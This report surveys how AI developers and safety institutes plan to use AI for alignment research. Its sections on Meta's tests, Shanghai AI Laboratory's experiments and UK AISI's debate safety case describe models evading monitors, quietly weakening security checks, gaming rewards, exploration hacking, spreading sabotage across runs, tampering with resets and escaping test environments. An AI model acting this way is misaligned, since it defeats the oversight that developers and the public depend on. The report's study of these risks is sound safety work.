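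Monitoring could become harder if Meta gives personal agents a fully private mode, in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants such a mode. A monitor could perhaps run inside it, but Meta's staff would then have to trust the monitor's alerts without seeing the conversations that triggered them.

Meta also tests whether a model could defeat a monitor. In one early test, Meta gives a model a main task and a side task with a competing objective, and checks whether it can do both well. For example, a model might fix a bug and quietly weaken a security check in the same program. A reviewer who looks only at the bug fix won't notice the weakened check. A model that passes the early tests faces harder ones, in which it has to identify and evade the monitoring system.

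The framework's examples of how well such a capable model must behave include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. If that score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, a model could meet the standard and still lie in up to 60% of them. Meta says these figures may change, and the test deliberately provokes dishonesty. But a model that only just met this standard would be a poor choice for monitoring other models or reporting on safety experiments.

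For future work on loss of control, Meta plans to expand its detection systems, keep models monitorable as they improve, prepare safety cases in advance and track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress. The framework does not propose using AI to do any of this research. It specifies no budget, but it makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for ensuring the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, money and computing power.

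Meta is also one of the few developers to describe how AI-assisted oversight could itself cause a loss of control. In the scenario its framework calls "loss of human oversight capacity", people hand supervision to AI because there is too much output for them to check, and then lose the skills they would need to take it back. Meta has not yet turned this into a formal test because it thinks the measurement methods are too immature.

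### Who checks Meta's models, and with what computing power?

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, decides whether the company can release a model. Outside experts take part "where appropriate". Meta promises to publish a report on each major release, covering its evaluations and the reasons for its decision, so outsiders can check some of the reasoning afterwards.

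Alexandr Wang, the current Chief AI Officer, has called for AI companies to go further by having external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launching a model, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Under Meta's framework, however, he or someone who reports to him makes the final decision.

Zuckerberg and Wang also present Meta's use of its computing power as a safety measure. Zuckerberg says the company will commit the "significant majority" of this computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. Wang calls such a race one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models.

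This could slow the automation of AI research at Meta, but it is not a commitment to alignment. If 70% of the computing power went to users, the company could use the other 30% to make models more capable, to align them, or both. The amount of computing power in that 30% would also grow as Meta bought more chips. OpenAI's old promise of 20% was badly defined, but it was at least explicitly for alignment.

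Meta's broader theory of safety relies on spreading AI widely. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Memo*, a commentary on the essay, says he recognises that this balance would collapse if one company reached recursive self-improvement first and pulled ahead of the others. His answer is that several companies should reach it at about the same time.

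The commentary's objection is that having many agents with different goals does not solve the problem of an agent that pursues its goal by methods nobody approved. This gap is serious because, if several companies trained their agents in similar ways, the agents could share the same fault, and a balance between the companies would do little to correct it.

### The case for improving AI together

Two researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, propose "co-improvement" as an alternative to recursive self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI to do research with people, instead of trying to remove people from the process as quickly as possible.

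Weston and Foerster begin by observing that AI has already taken over parts of its own development. Models once learned only by adjusting their internal parameters, while people chose the data, the goal and the design. Now models also create their own training tasks and judge their own answers. Weston helped develop some of these methods, including *Self-Rewarding Language Models* in 2024. Meta's researchers have therefore worked on AI that rates AI outputs, although the alignment plans in the company's framework don't include it. Weston and Foerster list the reliability of such judgements as an open problem.

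Under co-improvement, people and AI would work together at every stage of research: choosing the problem, building the benchmark, suggesting methods, designing and running the experiments, and analysing the errors. They would develop and test new safety and alignment methods in the same way, and would also work together on the values and the "constitution" (a written set of principles) that a model should follow.

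Weston and Foerster give two reasons why this would be faster. First, people and AI are currently good at different things, so a team should find important new ideas sooner than either would alone. Second, AI tends to improve at whatever developers train it to do. Its coding skills improved because companies worked hard on them, and Weston and Foerster expect it to get better at research collaboration in the same way if companies build benchmarks and training data for it.

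They think it is also safer because people can steer the work at each step. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of the goal that leaves out what people need. For example, a system rewarded for raising benchmark scores could choose a training method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. A researcher working alongside it could reject the method before later experiments depended on it.

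Weston and Foerster think AI will outpace people in more and more areas, so they do not expect people to remain equal partners. They think successful co-improvement will end, like self-improvement, in a superintelligence that can improve itself, but they recommend co-improvement as a safer way to get there. They hope people will have learned more along the way and had more chances to guide the result.

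Meta's head of AI research, Dawn Song, has a similar outlook. She said that the goal "is not to replace humans" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). But she was describing agents that do economically valuable work, so her remark is little evidence that Meta has adopted co-improvement as a plan for alignment.

### Does a human partner make research faster or safer?

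The paper states a position and reports no experiments, but other work is relevant to its claims. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same alignment benchmarks as their AI agents. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and the agents gained nothing from starting with the researchers' ideas.

This counts against the claim that collaboration is faster, at least for problems with a clear score. But the test is limited, because the researchers' ideas shaped only the agents' starting point, whereas Weston and Foerster want people involved throughout. People had also already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and human judgement may contribute most to those decisions.

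OpenAI's figures are more favorable to co-improvement, since people had to step in during many of the longer tasks that its agents completed successfully. But agents were completing far more of those tasks alone by October than in March, so the advantage of a human partner may not last.

Weston and Foerster present speed and safety as going together. As long as speed and safety do go together, a company has no reason to cut people out of research. If autonomous research becomes faster, a company that keeps people involved will lose time, and its competitors may decide to cut people out. Weston and Foerster do not explain what would make companies accept the delay.

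The safety claim has a different weakness, which is that a researcher can check a smaller share of the work as the AI runs more experiments. If a researcher can properly examine ten experiments a week, they can check half of them when the AI runs 20. When it runs 200, they can check only one in 20 and have to rely on the AI's summary of the rest. The researcher still approves each new direction, but that approval is a much weaker check on the AI's work.

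Meta's framework warns of much the same danger, that AI output may exceed people's capacity to supervise it. The speed-up that Weston and Foerster want would bring that point closer. Someone also has to make sure that the AI partner isn't steering the person, the way Google DeepMind's fact-checker steered raters who trusted it too much.

Weston and Foerster call scalable oversight a "related solution", and argue that people and AI should research the problem together. They suggest that AI could help find flaws in its own designs, and that an AI with superhuman ability in machine learning theory might even help people build provably safe systems. A proof would be a good answer where possible, since people or simple software could check it. For other work, an AI that reports flaws in its own design might leave some out, which is the problem that debate tries to solve.

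They also argue that greater capability can reduce harm. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, works today because the model does not recognize the trick, and a more capable model might. This is plausible for harms that come from a lack of understanding, but other problems, such as Gemini's overeagerness and Astra's ability to evade monitoring, seem to have grown with capability.

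*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines designing better machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". People would then have the least to contribute to joint research when mistakes were most dangerous.

Co-improvement is most convincing as an argument for people to keep choosing the goals and the measures of success, since mistakes there affect everything that follows. To show that it also makes research safer, its supporters would need to measure what the human contributes. An AI that did everything itself would get full marks on a benchmark that scored only the joint result. A better benchmark might plant errors in the AI's work and count how many the human partner caught.

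### How xAI's policy changed in ten months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published three versions of its framework between August 2025 and June 2026. In the first two, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), AI's clearest safety role was to filter conversations. The filters looked for narrow topics connected with biological and chemical weapons and returned a short refusal. They protect against people who misuse a model, and do little about a model with the wrong goals.

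xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, says more about loss of control. It names "scalable model oversight" as a central part of xAI's approach, along with training against deception and sycophancy and testing agents in closed environments. But it lost some of the detail that outsiders could have used to check on the company.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
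|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable model oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Central to work on loss of control |
| AI's share of xAI's code | May publish | May publish | Not mentioned |
| Lying on the MASK benchmark | Must be below 50% | Must be below 50% | No figure |
| Section on transparency and outside review | Yes | Yes | No |

xAI does not explain the term "scalable model oversight" in its framework. It may mean scalable oversight of the kind other developers study, such as debate, or software that automatically checks large numbers of conversations.

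In both 2025 versions, xAI said it might publish the percentage of its code that its models wrote, or other measures of how far it had automated AI research. It also suggested surveying employees about where AI was heading. xAI never promised to publish any of this, and the item on code has since been dropped. Such figures would have given outsiders some idea of how close the company was to automating its research, though not of how much of that research concerned alignment.

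The 50% limit on lying was a weak standard, but an outsider could have tested a Grok model against it. The 2026 version instead says xAI will weigh all the evidence and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also promises to fully assess xAI's frontier models at least once a year, and mentions using human experts to confirm test results.

Like earlier versions, the new framework calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That may be why it focuses on tendencies xAI can measure today, such as deception. It sets no date by which AI should contribute to alignment research and reserves no computing power for that work. xAI's researchers may have their own plans that a risk policy would have no reason to include.

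### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three dangerous capabilities: advanced autonomy, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first runs its most advanced models on general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If high scores suggest that a model might be dangerous, the company examines it in more depth.

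In the framework's sections on evaluation and mitigation, AI is mainly the thing being tested. To find out how dangerous a model could be, Microsoft may connect it to tools or have several copies of it work together. Microsoft leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to separate research.

Microsoft is more specific about outside checks. Qualified third parties either test a model themselves or review Microsoft's own tests. Internal experts who are independent of the team building the model decide when to bring them in. That independence is useful because the people building a model have the most to lose from a bad result. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft has also worked on evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and has set up a network of 18 universities to research priority risks.

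The framework also says that if Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until safeguards are adequate. The pledge does not specify whether AI would help develop those safeguards during the pause.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, has given a simpler rule, quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026): "if we can’t align it we should not build it." He calls his aim "Humanist Superintelligence", which Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* explains as AI that serves people, stays under their control and has no independent moral status. In an essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*, he writes that Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control".

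That trade would favour AI that helps people judge outputs over an automated researcher that chooses its own projects. It might also permit a closely supervised automated researcher, such as one that has to ask before each experiment. Suleyman's rule doesn't forbid either. A developer could use a model it considers aligned to help align the next one. But nobody can measure alignment directly, so the developer would first have to decide how much evidence of the first model's alignment is enough.

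Anthropic tells its model Claude that it may have moral status, and Suleyman thinks this will make Claude harder to control or turn off. According to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he argues that Claude's statements about its feelings are not independent evidence, because its training encourages them. By the same reasoning, if training rewards a model for saying that it or its successor is aligned, the developer needs other evidence of alignment.

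Some of that evidence could come from outside the company. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman wants the leading developers to coordinate on safety, which he says would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Outsiders would then know more about when AI is becoming able to do alignment research, but they would still need separate tests of whether it can be trusted with that work.

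Amazon, which also made the May 2024 commitments, published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The framework would require stronger safeguards for models that could automate AI research or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. This requirement does not show what Amazon expects AI to contribute to alignment, since a company can guard against automated research and still want to use it for that purpose, as OpenAI does.

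## What do Chinese developers plan?

Chinese developers have published less about using AI for alignment research than about testing their models and preventing misuse. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, reviewed official documents, research papers and blog posts up to 3 June 2026 and found no public strategy from DeepSeek or Alibaba. It did not rate Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

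More detailed work comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. They released the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second a year later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document by Concordia AI and Z.ai, that red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The second version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

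### What does "uncontrolled AI R&D" mean?

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models for these dangers. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas, including uncontrolled AI research and development. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of these areas in version 1.5 of the report. They chose 13 models to test, eight of them from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot but not DeepSeek.

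Amazon's framework is concerned with models that could automate AI research. The Shanghai researchers use "uncontrolled AI R&D" for something different, which is a model going wrong during its own development or as it changes itself. They describe three experiments:

- **Deceptive alignment:** does a model appear to pursue its developers' goal while secretly pursuing another?
- **Misevolution:** does an agent that stores memories and builds its own tools pick up unsafe shortcuts, or create and reuse malicious tools?
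- **Social influence:** do agents built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, become less safe when they absorb posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents?

Interacting on Moltbook did not seem to make the agents less safe. But in the misevolution tests, agents continued to game their rewards and reuse unsafe tools at rates the researchers call "non-negligible", and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

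This is a problem for any plan that relies on automated alignment researchers, because an agent that works on a project for weeks needs some kind of memory and will probably write its own tools. Suppose an agent skips a slow validation test, gets a good score and records the shortcut in its notes. It may then skip the test in every later experiment. Auditing the model before the project would not reveal this problem, because it arises later and is in the agent's notes. The developer would also have to keep auditing the notes and tools.

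These experiments do not measure how good a model is at research. A model could pass all three and be useless to an alignment researcher, so the results are little help in predicting when Chinese models might start to contribute to alignment work.

In the tests of deception, making 1–5% of the training data misaligned was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas. Reducing the share of bad examples made models only slightly more honest. If an AI wrote 100,000 training examples for its successor and 2% were flawed, a person who checked 50 at random would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no flawed examples.

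### Setting one AI against another

Liu and colleagues in Shanghai also tested some remedies, including one that uses AI to improve security. In their Red Team vs. Blue Team method, one AI attacks a computer system and another repairs it, over several rounds. For example, the attacker might get in through a login form. The defender rewrites the form, and the attacker looks for a way around the repair. The researchers report that this competition made repairs more successful.

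As in debate, one AI searches for flaws in another's work. But an attacker can prove that a flaw exists by breaking in, whereas a debater has to convince a judge. The method therefore suits crisp tasks such as security better than fuzzy ones. A developer could still use such a contest to find weak points in a testing environment before putting agents in it, which might prevent escapes like the one at OpenAI.

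Another remedy is to train models to resist persuasion by other models. This reduced the size of their opinion shifts by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities.

This might be useful for AI judges, some of which became less accurate after reading a debate. But a good judge has to change its verdict when an argument is right, and a model that ignored every argument would score perfectly on resistance. A developer would therefore also need to check that the training had not made the judge ignore correct objections.

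The researchers call their remedies preliminary. Z.ai's published description of the safeguards on its GLM-5.3 model mentions neither method. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems may use AI for oversight, but they are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model.

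Some Chinese researchers have also taken up OpenAI's term "superalignment". Yi Zeng directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, whose members contributed to Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Its authors all work at research institutes or a university rather than at AI companies. (Zeng was also one of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute.)

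### What still works after anyone can download the model?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. This affects which kinds of AI assistance are useful. A company that runs a model on its own servers can have a second AI monitor it, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the model themselves can easily remove the monitor. The developer also cannot take the model back or see how they use it.

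The effects of AI assistance during training should last longer, because it changes the model itself. If training with debate made a model more honest, people who downloaded it would get the more honest version. But they could train it further, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Even harmless data can weaken it by accident. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

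Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that someone could make from its weights. They also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Filtering is one of the most durable defences against misuse, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Filtering out misalignment would be much harder, because researchers do not yet know which training material leads to which capabilities, let alone which leads to the wrong goals.

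Tse and colleagues base the decision to release a model on its abilities, where people will run it, who might misuse it and what they could get it to do. They weigh these against how well society could withstand the harm, so a model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences but not in one without them. They give no formula for weighing these factors and leave the decision to the developer's judgement. This makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, particularly as a developer cannot release the weights in one country and keep them out of another.

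They deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they also warn that flaws in a popular base model, including an ability to game monitoring, spread to the products built on it, and that the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix. If one of those flaws were a tendency to undermine oversight, open release would make it harder to correct. Their argument is therefore a reason to include loss of control, even before there is direct evidence.

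Tse and colleagues discuss models that form a harmful intention in their reasoning while giving compliant answers. They want developers to disclose whether a monitor reads all of a model's reasoning or only its final answer, and which risks it does not cover. These disclosures would help outsiders judge an AI monitor, though OpenAI's experience suggests that even a monitor that reads everything may miss more as models improve.

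Open weights also help alignment research, because some of it requires direct access to a model's parameters, which outsiders cannot get through a company's online service. Chinese companies that release weights can therefore contribute to AI-assisted alignment without having a plan for it. For example, the coding experiments that tested when debate helps a weaker judge used Alibaba's Qwen models as both debaters and judges.

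Z.ai followed one of the framework's recommendations, staged release, with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging the release gave Z.ai time to find problems while it could still fix them for everyone. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying an open release.

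The framework advises any developer of open-weight models on release decisions. Unsurprisingly, it neither specifies when AI should take on safety research nor reserves computing power for that work.

### What do the companies say about themselves?

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It agreed that AI models should reason in ways people can understand, and that developers should be careful with training that might teach a model to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI endorsed the second principle in the same words, so the wording probably came from the survey. Z.ai did not explain how it applies either principle in training.

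Z.ai also reported that its Safety Center had at least ten full-time technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that detect unsafe content. The institute credits Z.ai with "some proactive safety research built into products". The institute also found that Alibaba, which divides safety work between its Qwen team and its security team, disclosed more about its models' tendency towards misalignment than its Chinese peers.

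Even so, all three Chinese companies received an F for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute criticised the Chinese companies for relying on government guidance, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That criticism seems harsh on Z.ai, which may have a good unpublished strategy, but outsiders can only give it credit for what it has published.

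Z.ai has been more open about its ambitions for capabilities. Its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a memo that the company would spend the next two years on advances such as autonomous agents and "fully self-training AI models" instead of seeking quick profits from applications, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. The two years are a period of research focus, not a deadline for achieving these advances. If a self-training model learned from its own judgements, Z.ai would need a way to check them.

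Tang also argued that real security comes from broad participation and oversight rather than from technological barriers. Mark Zuckerberg argues similarly for spreading AI widely. Outside scrutiny could reveal faults that Z.ai missed, if enough people have the skills and computing power to look for them.

### How do standards and industry promises affect what companies publish?

An older version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, but lists all three as signatories of a set of Chinese industry commitments last updated in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, however, reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of signatories.

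The signatories promise, among other things, to set up procedures for responding to security incidents and to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations. A company can keep both promises without explaining how it would align a more capable model. Some Chinese companies also signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers reports that none of these companies had fulfilled them.

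The government's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discussed the risk of losing control of AI and the danger that models might help terrorists obtain weapons knowledge, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework called for keeping AI "always under human control". TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants open-source developers and communities to tell users about a model's risks and specify which uses they prohibit.

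An article on AI added to China's Cybersecurity Law supports better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the article creates no new binding duties for developers. *AI Safety in China #26* describes much more practical guidance on present-day agents. After official warnings about OpenClaw, TC260 drafted a guide to deploying agents securely, from installation to uninstallation.

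Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Such priorities may help explain why Chinese companies publish more about misuse and product security than about alignment, since a company that followed this ranking would have little reason to publish a plan for automated alignment research.

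However, Chinese institutions do not consider the existing safeguards sufficient. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a government research academy, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and says that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. Speakers at a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 also discussed recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. They included Zhou Bowen, a co-author of the Shanghai laboratory's tests.

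## What do government AI safety institutes plan?

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, funds alignment research and studies whether AI could safely do some of it. In its agenda, automated alignment research is a subject to investigate rather than the institute's own way of working. UK AISI thinks AI may be able to search for and evaluate alignment methods on some parts of the problem but could get stuck on others, and it wants researchers to find out which. It suggests studying, for example, how coding agents game their rewards.

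### The British agenda and the Alignment Project

In May 2025, UK AISI's Alignment Team said it believed that no known technical safeguard would stay reliable once AI had passed human-level general intelligence. It therefore planned to take a promising alignment method, sketch the safety case a developer would need to rely on it, and look for gaps in the argument. It expected many of these gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, so specialists who had never worked on alignment could help solve them.

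UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for this research: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Many of the institute's listed questions concern scalable oversight and debate, but it wants to cover other areas in the same detail.

One of those areas is consistency training, which UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes as a way to align models without human labels. For example, a model that gives opposite verdicts on the same contract depending on who asks must be wrong at least once. Training could penalise the inconsistency without anyone reading the contract. But a model can be consistently wrong, so this method cannot fully replace good feedback.

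The institute funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which began with over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

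Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers, so several developers are helping to pay for research on a problem they need to solve. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects the institute selects and that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organization's plans.

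Only some of this research uses AI to align AI. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive. Another project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies the incentives and rules around AI systems. A third, at Stanford, tests a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Funding these projects does not commit the institute to using automated researchers.

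In February, the institute said applications for a second round of the fund would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute has also lost some of the people behind its agenda. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the Alignment Team were starting a nonprofit, which they later renamed Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports one donation to Resolution that is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

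### A safety case for an AI researcher

While still at the institute, Irving and Pfau helped write one of its safety case sketches, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025). It sets out what a developer would have to show before letting a slightly superhuman AI agent do research inside the company. The danger it examines most closely is sabotage, in which the agent deliberately produces false results.

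In their scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre. Developers give it a research question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does work that would take a human one to two weeks. It returns a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code. The sketch covers only the agent. The adviser would need a separate argument because it could manipulate the people it talks to. The developers would also have to show that the two copies could not conspire.

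The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate, with an AI model imitating the human judges. It must then defend four claims.

**The agent has learned to play the debate game well.** The developer needs a proof that good players can exist with a feasible amount of computing power, and evidence that training has produced them. Showing that the agent has stopped improving is not enough, because it might be holding back, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater could avoid mentioning a certain kind of bug so that training never rewards it for mentioning one.

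One possible check for exploration hacking is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, which they call a major gap.

**Playing well means giving correct answers.** The developer cannot check every answer directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process in which a judge rules on every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would have to prove that a short debate gives nearly the same answer as this exhaustive process, and then argue that the exhaustive process is usually right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof that addresses much of the first part, but it depends on the arguments being stable.

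The second part depends on the judges. A developer could compare their verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge proofs well may judge research plans badly. The AI that imitates them could also misrepresent their views. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so even a perfect judge might not notice a debater changing a word's meaning partway through. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgements will be one of the hardest parts of the case.

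**The agent stays honest while it works.** The developer continues to hold debates about the agent's actions and regularly retrains the agent on the results. The evidence for this claim is mostly practical, since the developer must show that it retrains often enough and updates every copy. The developer also puts each finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes all of them. If the debates were independent, a flaw with a 20% chance of surviving one would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surviving five. But a flaw that the judge could not recognise at all would survive all five.

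**The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.** Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every error is a deliberate step towards sabotage. The developer must estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would require and show that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

A low average error rate doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose each run contains 10,000 actions, the agent's error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. The agent would average ten bad actions per run, but it could reach that average by making none in nine runs and 100 in the tenth. The developer therefore has to retrain the agent during a run and stop it from coordinating with its earlier and later copies. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might tamper with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. An agent could also make many true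 but slightly misleading statements, which a debate about whether each one is true would miss.

The developer would also need to argue that the agent could not escape or smuggle out malicious code. The sketch does not develop these arguments, and they are more than a formality, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment in July 2026.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Even if researchers closed all the gaps, the argument would cover only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage before the next retraining. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will work in such settings. But an early automated alignment researcher might, and its work could help developers align those later systems.

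People who study safety engineering have also criticized the approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers more often use one to justify a finished system. The criticism applies only partly to this sketch, which includes limits set before training on how the agent will work and continued correction of the agent while it is in use.

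### How sound research can support a false conclusion

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine debate with other evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that the case could survive a flaw in one argument. This helps only if the arguments do not all fail for the same reason. The 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues treats such shared failures as one of its main worries. The paper's four authors, including Buhl, Pfau and Irving, all listed the institute as their affiliation.

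They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps check the next. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps produce evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the agent to work.

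The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research. The institute studies this risk separately, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frontier models sabotage research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab. Researchers could also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but they would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if the research looks convincing but is wrong, even without sabotage.

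In one of their examples, an agent writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose the developer starts with a 50% estimate that the successor is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the estimate is about 5%. This is around 50 times higher, even though the agent may have made no mistake in any individual paper.

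A reviewer can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but other connections, such as human reviewers' shared biases, are harder to spot. A group of papers can also depend on each other in ways that comparing them two at a time would not reveal. These connections may change over time. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

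A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Debate doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks a claim into parts from which the conclusion follows logically, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings that may share the same faults. Safety engineers have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a map can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

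Errors can also spread from one study to the next. At present, people usually design the measures of success that agents try to improve. If agents design them too, a subtle flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

Scientists often correct errors like these by building on each other's work. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have a safe way to discover such a mistake, because the decisive test could be what a misaligned AI does after its release. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's Alignment Team, suggests that capabilities research could have an advantage because its experiments are usually safe to try.

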